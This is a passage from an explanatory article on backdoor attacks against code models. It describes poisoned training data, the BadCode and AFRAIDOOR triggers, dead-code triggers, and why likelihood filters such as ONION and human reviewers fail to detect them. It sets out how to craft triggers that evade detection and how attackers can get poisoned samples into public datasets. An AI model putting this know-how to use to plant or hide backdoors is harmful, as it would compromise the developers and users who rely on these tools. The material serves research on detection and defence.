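# Natural-looking backdoor triggers in code models and why perplexity filters miss them

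## Code models, poisoned training data and the perplexity filter

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to classify, search, summarise, repair or write programs. Anyone who can alter its training examples can plant a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's output whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present in the input. The model behaves normally otherwise. In source code, the trigger can be valid, ordinary-looking text, such as a variable name or a statement that never runs. These are called natural-looking triggers, or semantic triggers in some papers.

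A common way to look for triggers is to run a language model over the data and flag any text it gives a low probability. These likelihood filters do well against gibberish but worse against text that programmers might have written anyway. Researchers disagree about how much worse, and about whether better statistics can compensate.

### What a poisoned defect detector learns

A defect detector is a code model that reads one function and labels it "defective" or "not defective". Researchers often train such detectors on Devign, a dataset with 21,854 C functions for training. An attacker could take 1% of these, about 219 functions, add the letters `rb` to a name in each one, and label them all "not defective". The added letters don't change how the program runs.

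*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that CodeBERT, a widely used code model, is 62.00% accurate on clean functions after training on this data, compared with 63.50% after training on clean data. Few developers would notice the difference. But when the marker is present, the poisoned model always outputs "not defective".

The model learns the trigger because training adjusts it to reduce its total error over all the samples, clean and poisoned. Real evidence of a defect is subtle, and even the clean model is wrong on more than a third of functions. The letters `rb`, by contrast, predict the label of 219 functions perfectly. Learning this association removes the error on those functions and adds almost no error elsewhere, since the marker hardly ever occurs in clean code.

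Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, put this in a general form. A backdoor is a pair of functions. The trigger operation t turns an input x into a slightly different input t(x), here by adding the marker. The target operation r turns the correct output y into the output that the attacker wants, r(y), here always "not defective". The poisoned training set is a mixture of clean pairs (x, y) and altered pairs (t(x), r(y)), and the poisoning rate is the share of altered pairs in the whole. For a trained model F, the attack success rate is the probability that the trigger gets the attacker his output:

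attack success rate = P[ F(t(x)) = r(y) ]

The target can be an output that varies with the input instead of a fixed label. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi note that a backdoor in a model that describes code in English might put the words "This method is thread safe" in front of an otherwise correct description.

An attack success rate means little without a baseline. Even the detector trained on clean data mistakenly labels 27.76% of the marked inputs "not defective". Sun and colleagues measured average rates of 99.24% for poisoned detectors and 30.82% for clean ones across five ways of planting a trigger. The gap between the two rates measures the backdoor's effect, so a defence that brings the rate down to about 30% has done all it can be expected to do.

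### Who can plant the marker

Most organisations collect the code they train models on from public platforms such as GitHub or Stack Overflow, or download a dataset that someone else collected there. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) notes that almost nothing prevents an attacker from publishing or altering a public repository, and that an attacker can also modify an existing dataset and pass it on. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) adds two other routes, pull requests to popular projects and snippets posted on developer forums. Data collectors tend to prefer popular repositories, but an attacker can make a repository look popular by using the promotion services mentioned in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which sell stars and commits.

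These papers share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what each side can do. The attacker controls some of the training data but cannot choose the model's architecture, interfere with its training or edit the finished model. He may not know which model the developer will use. Once the model is in service, he can send it inputs, as any user can. In the running example, he might submit a flawed function with `rb` in a variable name and expect the detector to let it through.

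The developer can try to stop this by cleaning the dataset before training or by screening each input after deployment. Cleaning the dataset is harder in one respect, because she does not know what the trigger looks like, what output it is tied to, or whether there is any poison at all. Sun and colleagues assume the defender has only a small collection of known-clean code in the same programming language. That seems a fair assumption for a common language, though it shifts some of the trust from the dataset to the source of the clean code.

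Whether an attacker could realistically plant enough samples depends a good deal on the poisoning rate. For Devign, 1% means about 219 functions, which one person could publish. The code-search dataset that Sun and colleagues use has 251,820 training samples, so the same rate requires more than 2,500 poisoned samples, all of which must survive any selection and deduplication by the collector. The experiments assume the poisoned samples are already in the training data and do not test whether they would get in.

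### Surprise and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word, name or symbol) given the tokens before it. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, one with probability 1/8 carries 3. For a text of n tokens a₁ … aₙ, the average surprise, also called cross-entropy, is

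H = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

perplexity = 2^H

Take the line `return x * x ;`, which has five tokens, and suppose that a language model gives them these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1/4 | 2 |
| `x` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `*` | 1/8 | 3 |
| `x` | 1/2 | 1 |
| `;` | 1/2 | 1 |

The surprises add up to 10 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens.

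With the marker added, the variable becomes `x_rb`. If the model gives its first appearance a probability of 1/1024, or 10 bits, and nothing else changes, the total rises to 17 bits, the average to 3.4 and the perplexity to about 10.6. The marker stands out in a single short line, but functions are longer. The Python functions that Yang and colleagues use average more than 120 input tokens. In a function of just 100 tokens averaging 2 bits each, the same 7 extra bits raise the average to 2.07 and the perplexity from 4 to 4.2, which is well within the ordinary variation between functions. Averaging over a whole function therefore dilutes the effect of a small trigger, whether or not the trigger looks natural.

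### Why code is predictable enough for this to work

A perplexity filter is useful only if clean code has low perplexity. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) provided evidence that it does. They argued that programming languages are flexible in theory, but that the programs people write are mostly simple and repetitive. For example, a programmer who has typed `for(i=0;i<10` will nearly always continue with `;i++){`. In this literature, naturalness means how predictable human-written code is to a statistical language model.

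Their model was a very plain one. An n-gram model looks only at the last n − 1 tokens and counts. In a 4-gram model, the probability that a₄ follows a₁a₂a₃ is the number of times the four occur together in the training text, divided by the number of times the first three occur with anything after them:

p(a₄ | a₁a₂a₃) = count(a₁a₂a₃a₄) / count(a₁a₂a₃∗)

A sequence that never occurred would get probability zero and therefore infinite surprise. In practice a correction called smoothing reserves a little probability for unseen sequences, so an unfamiliar token gets a large but finite surprise.

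Hindle and colleagues trained such models on nine-tenths of a Java project and measured the average surprise on the remaining tenth. They repeated this over ten splits for each of ten projects. If every distinct token in a project were equally likely, the average would be between 13 and 17 bits. For English text, the average fell from about 10 bits with single-word counts to just under 8 with longer contexts. For Java, it fell much further, to under 2 bits in some cases. In perplexity terms, that is a choice among fewer than four tokens, compared with roughly 250 for English. Nearly all of the improvement came from sequences of up to three or four tokens, so a short window captures most of what an n-gram model can learn about code.

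Hindle and colleagues removed comments before measuring, so their figures don't cover triggers in comments. Much of the regularity they found was specific to individual projects. A model trained on one Java project always had higher average surprise on the other nine than on held-out code from its own. Each project has its own names and conventions, so a harmless function from an unfamiliar project can look improbable too. Brackets, semicolons and keywords also account for some of the low overall figure. Without them, code is less repetitive than it appears from the headline numbers, and what remains includes names, where our `rb` appears.

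### ONION and the odd word out

The best-known likelihood filter, *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), comes from research on English text. It is based on the observation that nearly all attacks at the time inserted a word or sentence unrelated to its surroundings. A typical trigger was the meaningless word "cf", as in "I really love cf this 3D movie." An ordinary language model gives "cf" a very low probability there, and deleting it makes the sentence read smoothly again.

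ONION turns that into a score for every word. It computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text, then deletes each word i in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what is left. The suspicion score is the difference:

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A large positive score means the text becomes much more predictable without the word. For example, suppose the five words of "I love cf this movie" carry 4, 5, 17, 9 and 5 bits. The average is 8 bits and the perplexity is 256. "This" carries 9 bits partly because it follows a nonsense word. If deleting "cf" lowers "this" to 4 bits and "movie" to 3, the average falls to 4 bits and the perplexity to 16, so "cf" scores 256 − 16 = 240. Deleting "movie" instead leaves 35 bits over four words, which gives a perplexity of about 431 and a score of about −175. "Movie" gets a negative score because removing it gives "cf" more weight in the average.

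ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold before the text reaches the model. Qi and colleagues computed the perplexities with GPT-2, a general-purpose language model, and set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on clean validation text, or at zero if they had no such text. The design was sensible for its setting because it needs no knowledge of the trigger or access to the training data, and it works on a model that somebody else has already backdoored. Against five attacks on three English datasets, it reduced attack success by more than 40 percentage points on average and accuracy on clean text by about one point. In one of these attacks, which planted rare words in film reviews, the backdoor always fired if the filter left the trigger word in and fired 18% of the time if the filter removed it.

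In the same paper's examples, the planted word "mb" scores 86.88, while the innocent word "soccer", in a review that contains no trigger, scores 86.90, so no threshold can remove "mb" and keep "soccer". The harmless words that ONION removed by mistake were mostly rare, as one would expect, because perplexity measures only how unusual a word is. The filter was also weaker against whole-sentence triggers. For one English classifier, it cut the attack success rate by 60 points for rare-word triggers but by only 24 for a fixed sentence. *RAP* (2021), which proposes a rival defence, explains that a natural sentence hardly changes the perplexity. Qi and colleagues also concede that triggers made to fit their context, or made by substituting words instead of adding them, are hard for ONION to catch.

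ONION is still a standard point of comparison, and how well it works still depends heavily on the attack. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), on a dataset of news articles, it reduced one attack's success rate to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model attacked, and left another's at 100%.

For use on code, Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on source code. Sun and colleagues moved the filter from deployed inputs to the training set, which changes the effect of a mistake. Mistakenly removing the word "soccer" from a film review leaves the rest of the review intact, whereas a data filter usually discards the whole sample.

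### Keeping score

A detector's recall is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. In the test on film reviews, ONION removed the trigger word from 690 of 912 poisoned reviews, a recall of 76%. It also removed at least one ordinary word from 524 of 1,821 clean reviews. Removing these words did little harm to the classifier, but a developer who discarded every sample with a flagged word would have a false positive rate of 29%.

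This problem gets worse as functions get longer. If each clean token independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a clean function of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of containing at least one that did.

Because poisoned examples are rare, even a seemingly low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. The Devign example has about 219 poisoned functions and 21,635 clean ones. A detector with perfect recall and a 10% false positive rate would flag all 219 poisoned functions and about 2,160 clean ones, or about ten false alarms for every poisoned function. A developer with plenty of data can delete everything flagged, but someone trying to trace the attacker won't want to read through that many functions.

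Yang and colleagues use their own measure, the detection success rate. Their detector ranks all samples by suspicion and removes a fixed number, β times the true number of poisoned samples. The printed formula divides the number of poisoned samples caught by the number removed, which equals recall when β is 1. When β is 1.5, the formula cannot give a value above 67%, yet some of the reported values are above 99%, so the published figures make sense only if they are all recall.

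Researchers who accept these definitions still draw different conclusions about natural-looking triggers. Results like those of Yang and colleagues support the view that likelihood filters cannot detect them, because a trigger to which a language model assigns high probability does not raise perplexity. Sun and colleagues argue that poisoning still makes code less natural, and that a filter can find the trigger by adding up each token's effect over the whole dataset instead of judging one function at a time. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi look for the trace that a trigger leaves in the internal representations of a model trained on the poisoned data, rather than using the likelihood of the text.

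## How triggers in code are made to look ordinary

How well a detector works depends on what the trigger looks like, and source code gives an attacker many options because much of its wording doesn't affect how the program runs. Changing a word in an English sentence usually changes its meaning, but a programmer can rename a variable from `count` to `n` without changing what the program does, as long as she uses the new name consistently and it isn't reserved or already taken.

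She can also write the same calculation in many forms. For example, she can replace a `for` loop with a `while` loop, or insert a statement that never runs into a function. Researchers call these changes semantics-preserving transformations because they don't alter what the program does.

If a function has five local variables and each can take any of 15,000 names, renaming alone gives about 7.6 × 10²⁰ equivalent versions. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* that an attacker can safely rename variables or insert dead code (code that never runs or has no effect) without analysing what the program does. Most triggers in the literature use one of these two edits.

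### From dead code to ordinary names

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi illustrate their triggers on a function that squares a number:

```
def f(x):
    r = x * x
    return r
```

A fixed trigger adds the same piece of dead code to every poisoned sample. With the one that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, the function would become:

```
def f(x):
    if random() < 0:
        raise Exception("Fail")
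    r = x * x
    return r
```

Since `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, the condition is never true and the exception never occurs. The code is valid, but a programmer would have no reason to write it, and it appears word for word in every poisoned sample.

With a grammatical trigger, the attacker varies the dead code by drawing each statement from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building statements with random choices. The toy grammar in Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's paper chooses between `if` and `while`, compares `random()` with a number from −100 to 0, and prints one of four messages. One function might receive `if random() < -3: print("s1")` and the next `while random() < -71: print("s4")`. If the numbers are whole, there are 2 × 101 × 4 = 808 possible statements. A search for one exact string would miss nearly all of them, though they share an obvious structure.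 Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi expected the variation to make the backdoor harder to plant, but it worked almost as well as the fixed trigger.

Some dead code is hard to detect automatically, so a developer may not be able to delete all of it before training. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* recommends removing dead code through human review and static analysis, which examines code without running it. That should catch a condition like `1 < 0`. But Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that a widely used C compiler, on its highest optimisation setting, cannot determine that `sin(x) < -2` is always false, and that a verification tool for Java also fails to prove it. A developer who knew about such conditions could write a rule to catch them, but the attacker could then choose a different condition.

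Other triggers are changes to existing code. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), which takes its triggers from earlier studies, includes one that replaces a number with an equivalent expression, such as `20` with `(4 + 6) * 2`. Attackers have more options when they change names. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) gives `testo_init` as an example of a hidden trigger in a defect detector, and treats triggers in names as a more serious threat than inserted statements.

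The `rb` in the running example comes from BadCode, an attack that Sun, Chen and colleagues published in *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023), two years before their work on detection. BadCode adds a short token to an existing name, so `function()` might become `function_aux()`. It targets code search, where a developer types a query in English and a model ranks functions by how well they match. The attacker picks a common query word, such as "file", and trains the model to rank any function containing the token highly when the query includes that word.

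For each target query word, BadCode looks for trigger tokens that are common in code described by that word but not in code described by other target words. For "file", it found `rb`, `wb`, `xt`, `il` and `ite`. It then adds a token to the name of either the function or its least frequent variable, which keeps the edit small. The attacker can use one token throughout or draw from a set of five.

Here the smaller edit was also more effective. Across two models and three query words, clean models placed the marked functions 47% of the way down the list on average. A single BadCode token moved them to 11%, and the set of five moved them to 23%. Dead code moved them only to 28% with a fixed trigger and 31% with a grammatical one.

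Some of these tokens look more ordinary than others. Python programmers use `rb` and `wb` as codes for reading and writing binary files, so either would fit in a function that handles files. But in one example the variable `expired` becomes `expired_ite`, and it's hard to imagine a programmer choosing that name. Sun and colleagues say such extensions are common in code, which is certainly true of `_aux` but less obviously of `_ite`.

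Six computer science undergraduates also tried to spot BadCode's triggers, working in two groups of three that decided by majority vote. Each test contained 100 functions, 25 of them with a trigger. The groups found 23 and 25 of the functions with grammatical dead code, but only 8 and 10 of those with a BadCode token. This was still better than chance, since the group that found 8 had flagged about 20 functions, and 20 random picks would have found 5 on average.

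AFRAIDOOR, by Yang and colleagues, goes further by replacing whole names and choosing different replacements for each function. In an example from *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026), it changes `path` to `data` to obtain an output about data, so a call like `open(path)` would become `open(data)`. Because the variables, their positions and their new names differ between functions, the poisoned samples need not share any string. Researchers call these adaptive triggers, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) lists them as one of three main types, alongside fixed and grammatical triggers. More recent attacks change the coding style instead of the names, for instance by writing `i = i + 1` instead of `i++`. Attacks on models that write code can also use comments and prompts.

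*Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* points out that the developer, too, can rename every identifier in the dataset according to a standard scheme, which removes any trigger hidden in a name. This also removes whatever the model could have learned from the original names, which programmers usually choose to describe what the code does.

This order, from dead code to adaptive renaming, reflects how easily a person would notice the trigger. A language model may rank the triggers differently. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) applied several semantics-preserving transformations to a test set and measured the code's average surprise before and after, using a 2-gram version of the model from Hindle and colleagues. Only renaming raised it, while the other transformations left the code about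 as predictable as before, or more so. The effect of renaming must depend on the new names, and a 2-gram model uses only the previous token as context, so this doesn't settle how a stronger model would score AFRAIDOOR. But it is a reason not to assume that the edits people overlook also have the lowest perplexity.

### How adversarial perturbations differ

Renaming and dead code also appear in research on adversarial perturbations, a different kind of attack. The attacker leaves the training data alone and searches for a change to one input that causes an already trained model to make a mistake.

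Yefet and colleagues showed that renaming or adding a single variable could change the output of code2vec, a model that suggests a name for a Java method. Given a method that sorts an array, the model correctly predicted "sort" with 98.54% probability. When they renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction became "contains", with 99.97% probability. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` to the original method instead changed the prediction to "escape", with 100% probability. They also tested a model that fills in missing variables in C# code. Renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj` in one method caused the model to predict the wrong variable in a different method.

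The difference between the two attacks is easiest to see in terms of what each one adjusts. Let θ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and let J be the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from a given answer. Ordinary training takes the samples as given and looks for good weights:

choose θ to minimise Σ J(θ, x, y)

An adversarial search takes the weights as given and looks for a program x′ that is equivalent to x but produces the wrong answer y_bad:

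choose x′ to minimise J(θ, x′, y_bad)

Yefet and colleagues pick a promising new name using the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input. They try the name, check the model's output, and repeat if necessary.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses the trigger operation t and the target operation r, and then the developer's own training does the rest:

choose θ to minimise Σ J(θ, x, y) + Σ J(θ, t(x), r(y))

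The first sum covers the clean samples and the second covers the poisoned ones. Training adjusts the weights to respond to the trigger, whereas an adversarial search has to find an input that works on the existing weights.

| | Backdoor trigger | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| When does the attack happen? | It starts before training and pays off after deployment | After training |
| What does the attacker alter? | Training samples, and later the inputs he sends | A single input |
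| Is the model already fixed? | No, it learns from the altered samples | Yes |
| Who chooses the tokens? | The attacker | A search guided by the model |
| Does one pattern work on many inputs? | Usually, because training reinforces it | Usually not |

An adversarial search has to use whatever tokens happen to fool the model, so it can end up with strings like `scsqbhj`. A poisoner can instead choose an ordinary token and train the model to respond to it. A filter that detects adversarial perturbations by their low probability may therefore miss a well-chosen trigger.

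An adversarial search can restrict itself to names that look natural. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), human judges consistently considered code from ALERT, a search that takes naturalness into account, to be natural, and code from an older method that ignores it to be unnatural. However, the restriction seems to make attacks less successful. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five attacks on three models and found that those with high success rates tended to be slow and to produce less natural code. Names predicted from the surrounding code gave the best-quality results, and random names gave the worst.

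BadCode avoids tokens that are common everywhere because they make poor triggers, so a poisoner cannot use the most ordinary name available.

A developer who finds a suspicious name that changes a model's output on many inputs can't conclude that someone poisoned the training data, because unpoisoned models have similar weaknesses. Researchers have found universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors across a wide range of inputs to an unpoisoned model. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness, which it calls natural backdoors, in code models trained on clean data. The model learns an accidental correlation between a name and a label, and adding that name to other functions can change the labels the model gives them. These backdoors were widespread across the 44 combinations of model, task and target examined,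 though weaker than planted ones. The paper distinguishes them from universal perturbations because the correlation comes from the training data, while an attacker optimises a universal perturbation, which need not resemble anything in the data.

### How AFRAIDOOR combines the two

AFRAIDOOR makes backdoor triggers by adversarial search. The attacker first uses clean code to train their own small model, which Yang and colleagues call the crafting model. For each function they want to poison, they search for variable names that push the crafting model towards a chosen output, rename the variables, and label the function with that output. They then add these samples to the dataset.

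A model can learn a trigger that is different every time if the versions have something in common. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the task was to name a function from its body, the target output was always "Load data". The search therefore selected names that the crafting model associated with loading data. The names vary from function to function, but their shared association with the target output gives the developer's model something consistent to learn.

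The model used to craft the triggers does not have to resemble the developer's. Yang and colleagues deliberately used a simple one, with a different design from the three models they attacked (CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5). Without any defence, their attack, AFRAIDOOR, succeeded on between 93.78% and 98.53% of triggered inputs, while fixed and grammatical dead-code triggers succeeded on all of them. The functions where AFRAIDOOR failed averaged about 50 tokens, compared with 77 where it succeeded. Yang and colleagues attribute this to short functions having fewer names to change.

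AFRAIDOOR gets this variety by using a search to choose the names, though the attacker still chooses the output. The search requires only that each name be valid and not already in use, not that it look ordinary. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* criticises the search for choosing each name independently, which can produce a combination that makes the attack less effective. Names chosen separately may also read oddly together. Yang and colleagues tested whether AFRAIDOOR's triggers look natural to human readers.

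### What three developers could and could not find

Three software engineers with at least four years of Python experience tried to pick out poisoned samples after being given an explanation of data poisoning and backdoors. They did not know what the triggers looked like. Each read three sets of 375 samples, one for each type of trigger, drawn from datasets in which 5% of the samples were poisoned.

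| Trigger | Average share of poisoned samples found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 100% | 44 minutes |
| Grammatical dead code | 88.89% | 67 minutes |
| AFRAIDOOR | 4.45% | 126 minutes |

The individual results are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each set contained about 15 poisoned samples. For AFRAIDOOR, one engineer found none and the other two found one each, for a total of 2 detections in about 45 chances.

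The two engineers may have found those two poisoned samples by luck. Yang and colleagues report "false positive rates" of 95% to 100% for AFRAIDOOR, but someone who flagged 95% of the clean samples would be unlikely to miss nearly all the poisoned ones. The figures make more sense as the share of flagged samples that were clean. If so, one engineer flagged 20 samples and the other 23, and each found one poisoned sample. Twenty samples picked at random from a set of 375 with 15 poisoned would include 0.8 poisoned samples on average.

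The interviews help explain the gap. One engineer noticed the same exception handler three times while skimming, then used his editor's search function to find the rest. The perfect score for fixed triggers therefore has as much to do with repetition as with how odd the code looks. A second engineer said that searching didn't work for the grammatical triggers, so he had to reread the code for similar snippets. AFRAIDOOR's triggers had no recurring snippet to find, and the first engineer ended up flagging code that looked messy.

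Because all three readers had the same experience, the study shows that dead code can be much easier to spot than AFRAIDOOR's renaming, but three readers are too few to estimate how often developers in general would miss the renaming. Even for one reader, finding 1 sample in 15 is statistically compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 32%, and another reader might have a better strategy. Yang and colleagues report that the differences are significant at p < 0.01 using a rank-sum test, which compares the order of values in two groups. But three values can be ranked against three others in only 20 ways, so the test's two-sided p-value cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.1.

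The task also differed from ordinary code review. The engineers knew that some samples were poisoned, and they had hundreds of functions to compare. A reviewer who sees a single contribution and has no reason for suspicion might overlook the fixed trigger too. But she might also know the project well enough to wonder why someone had renamed `path` to `data`, and the engineers in the study had no such knowledge.

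### Two meanings of "semantic trigger"

Papers on code backdoors often call a trigger "semantic" if it preserves what the program does. All the triggers described so far are semantic in this sense, including `if random() < 0`, which doesn't look at all natural.

In the other sense, the meaning of the input activates the backdoor. For example, a model might misbehave whenever a request concerns a certain subject, however the user words it. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (2023) makes a related distinction between triggers the attacker inserts into an input and triggers already in it.

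The two senses affect detection differently. A trigger that preserves a program's behaviour is still an edit, and a filter can check the text for signs of it. If the trigger is the meaning of a request, there may be no edit to find, because an honest user could have written the same words. BadCode has elements of both. The developer types "file" for her own reasons, so a filter on her queries would find nothing unusual. The attacker only has to alter the code, and a filter would have to detect that change from a few extra letters in a name.

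## The case that likelihood filters cannot see these triggers

To evade a likelihood filter, a trigger only has to change perplexity by less than it varies across ordinary code. Five mechanisms make this likely: harmless names are often rare, one token has little effect on a long function's average, the parts of a trigger can make each other predictable, a name becomes less surprising when it is repeated, and the filter doesn't check the output that the attacker has paired with the text.

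Some of these mechanisms would protect any trigger in code, including crude dead code that a person would notice immediately. If a filter also misses crude triggers, its failure to catch natural-looking ones is weak evidence that their naturalness hides them. Most of the evidence comes from ONION, a filter that scores each token by how much perplexity falls when it is deleted.

### What ONION's score depends on

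It's easier to work here in nats, the unit of surprise for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and perplexity becomes e^H instead of 2^H. Take a function of n tokens with average surprise H. Token i carries sᵢ nats, and deleting it raises the surprise of the remaining tokens by gᵢ nats in total. (If deletion makes them easier to predict, gᵢ is negative.) That leaves nH − sᵢ + gᵢ nats over n − 1 tokens, so ONION's score is

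fᵢ = e^H − e^((nH − sᵢ + gᵢ)/(n − 1)) = e^H · [1 − e^(−(sᵢ − gᵢ − H)/(n − 1))]

For a long function this is close to

fᵢ ≈ e^H · (sᵢ − gᵢ − H)/(n − 1)

A token therefore gets a positive score only if deleting it lowers the text's total surprise by more than the average surprise per token. The score shrinks as the function gets longer. It also scales with the perplexity of the whole text, which is far lower for code than for English, so a threshold chosen for film reviews does not work for C functions.

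Suppose a function has 101 tokens, one of which is the trigger. The other 100 have a total surprise of 100 nats, including 9 nats from a harmless but unusual name. For simplicity, assume that deleting a token doesn't change the surprise of any other token, so gᵢ is zero.

If the trigger carries 8 nats, the total is 108 nats and the perplexity is e^(108/101), or 2.913. Deleting the trigger leaves 100 nats over 100 tokens and a perplexity of 2.718, for a score of 0.195. Deleting the harmless name leaves 99 nats and a perplexity of 2.691, for a score of 0.222. The same calculation for a trigger of only 2 nats gives the second row:

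| Trigger's surprise | Trigger's score | Harmless name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 nats | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| 2 nats | 0.027 | 0.211 |

A trigger token with a surprisal of 8 nats has a probability of about 1 in 3,000. That makes it an unnatural choice, but its surprisal is still lower than the harmless name's. At 2 nats, or a probability of about 1 in 7, the trigger's surprisal is roughly an eighth of the harmless name's.

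### Ordinary code is full of unusual words

English writers mostly draw on a shared vocabulary, while programmers make up names as they go, so a likelihood filter wrongly flags many more words in code. The problem exists even in English. Qi and colleagues found that the non-trigger words ONION removed by mistake were rarer than average, with a mean frequency rank of about 637,000, compared with 148,000 for all words in the film-review dataset.

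In their work on detecting poisoned code, Sun and colleagues inserted the dead statement `if (exp(0.94) >= 11) print("exception");` into a C function and computed ONION's score for every token. Some harmless tokens, including `static` and `uint8_t`, scored above zero, while every token of the trigger scored below zero. In another function, the harmless name `hex` scored higher than the planted `rb`.

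A stronger language model doesn't necessarily help. When Sun and colleagues used CodeBERT to compute the scores, the average for `rb` was 0.0009, the same as for the harmless fragment `oid` and less than a quarter of the average for `Context`. A much simpler language model clearly separated `rb` from the rest. They attribute this to the fact that a model like CodeBERT predicts each token from the whole input, so one inserted token has little effect on it.

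A developer cleaning a dataset must also use token scores to decide whether a whole function is poisoned. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), which compares defences on English text, treats a large change in perplexity after a deletion as the sign of a poisoned sample. If a function's score is its highest token score, the example function scores 0.2110 before the attack. Adding the 2-nat trigger lowers this to 0.2108. The harmless name sets the score in both cases, and the trigger makes the function look slightly cleaner by lengthening it.

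Function length causes a separate problem for filters that apply one threshold to the whole dataset. Dividing by n − 1 affects every token in a function equally, so it doesn't change their order, but these filters also compare tokens from functions of different lengths. An 8-nat trigger that scores 0.195 among 101 tokens scores only 0.038 among 501, if the rest of the code still averages 1 nat per token. A harmless, mildly unusual token of 3 nats in a function of 51 tokens scores about 0.107. Any threshold low enough to catch the trigger in the long function would also catch the harmless token in the short one.

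The BadCode attack of Sun and colleagues exploits this by adding only a short token to one name, whereas a dead statement adds a dozen or more tokens, any of which might stand out.

Results on English text suggest that length does matter in practice. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) found that ONION could not defend a classifier of IMDB film reviews, which are whole documents rather than single sentences. That paper proposes a competing defence, so its comparison may be biased against ONION. It also points out that ONION has to rerun the language model for every deleted word, which makes long inputs slow to check. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on code, ONION with a 7-billion-parameter model took more than 23 hours to check the defect-detection data and 43 hours to check the code-search data.

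### Why deleting one token may not help

In the examples so far, deleting a token had no effect on its neighbours, but real deletions do affect them. In English, this usually helps ONION. For instance, deleting "cf" also lowers the surprise of the words after it, so gᵢ is negative and the score goes up.

Dead code can have the opposite effect because its tokens make one another predictable. In the statement `if random() < 0:`, the name `random` may be unexpected, but the brackets after it are almost certain. Deleting `random` leaves `if () < 0:`, which no programmer would write. Suppose `random` carries 8 nats, and without it the closing bracket and the `<` together carry 8.9 nats more than before. Deletion then raises the total by 0.9 nats. In a function of 101 tokens and 108 nats, `random` would score about −0.06, so the filter would rate it less suspicious than an average token. This would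 explain why every trigger token in Sun and colleagues' example scored below zero, even though the statement was plainly out of place.

Triggers of several words are also hard to filter in English text. *BadPre* (2021), an attack on general-purpose language models, evaded ONION by placing two trigger words side by side. In most sentences, ONION removed only one of them, even with a threshold strict enough to risk removing many ordinary words. The remaining trigger word was enough to set off the backdoor.

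Leftover words can also defeat ONION when a developer uses it to clean training data. Qi and colleagues used it to delete suspicious words from a training set of film reviews. This reduced the attack success rate by 87 percentage points for a backdoor triggered by rare words, but by only 3 points for one triggered by a whole sentence. They attribute the small reduction to ONION rarely removing the entire sentence, so the model learned to treat the remaining words as the trigger. A developer who discards the whole sample avoids this problem if at least one trigger token exceeds the threshold.

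Some triggers have no particular word for a filter to delete. *Syntactic* backdoors in English put every poisoned sentence into the same grammatical template, but the words vary. According to *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), changes in perplexity no longer reveal these triggers, and ONION does poorly against them. The closest equivalent in code is a trigger based on coding style.

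However, these arguments mainly apply to deleting tokens one at a time. A filter could delete several tokens together, and Qi and colleagues tested two search methods that do. They concluded that neither beat ordinary ONION overall and that both took much longer. But one of them, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters promising sets of deletions, did better against sentence triggers. Averaged over three datasets and three kinds of model, it reduced the attack success rate by 62 points, compared with 38 for ordinary ONION. It also reduced accuracy on clean text by about 5 points, compared with 1 for ordinary ONION. The perplexity of the text therefore did contain evidence of the trigger, and single deletions missed much of it. Both of the main studies of ONION on code used single deletions.

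### Why a renamed variable becomes expected

A variable usually appears several times in a function, and an attacker who renames it must change every occurrence or the program will break. This repetition doesn't necessarily make the trigger easier to find, because a language model that uses the whole function as context will give the new name a much higher probability once it has appeared.

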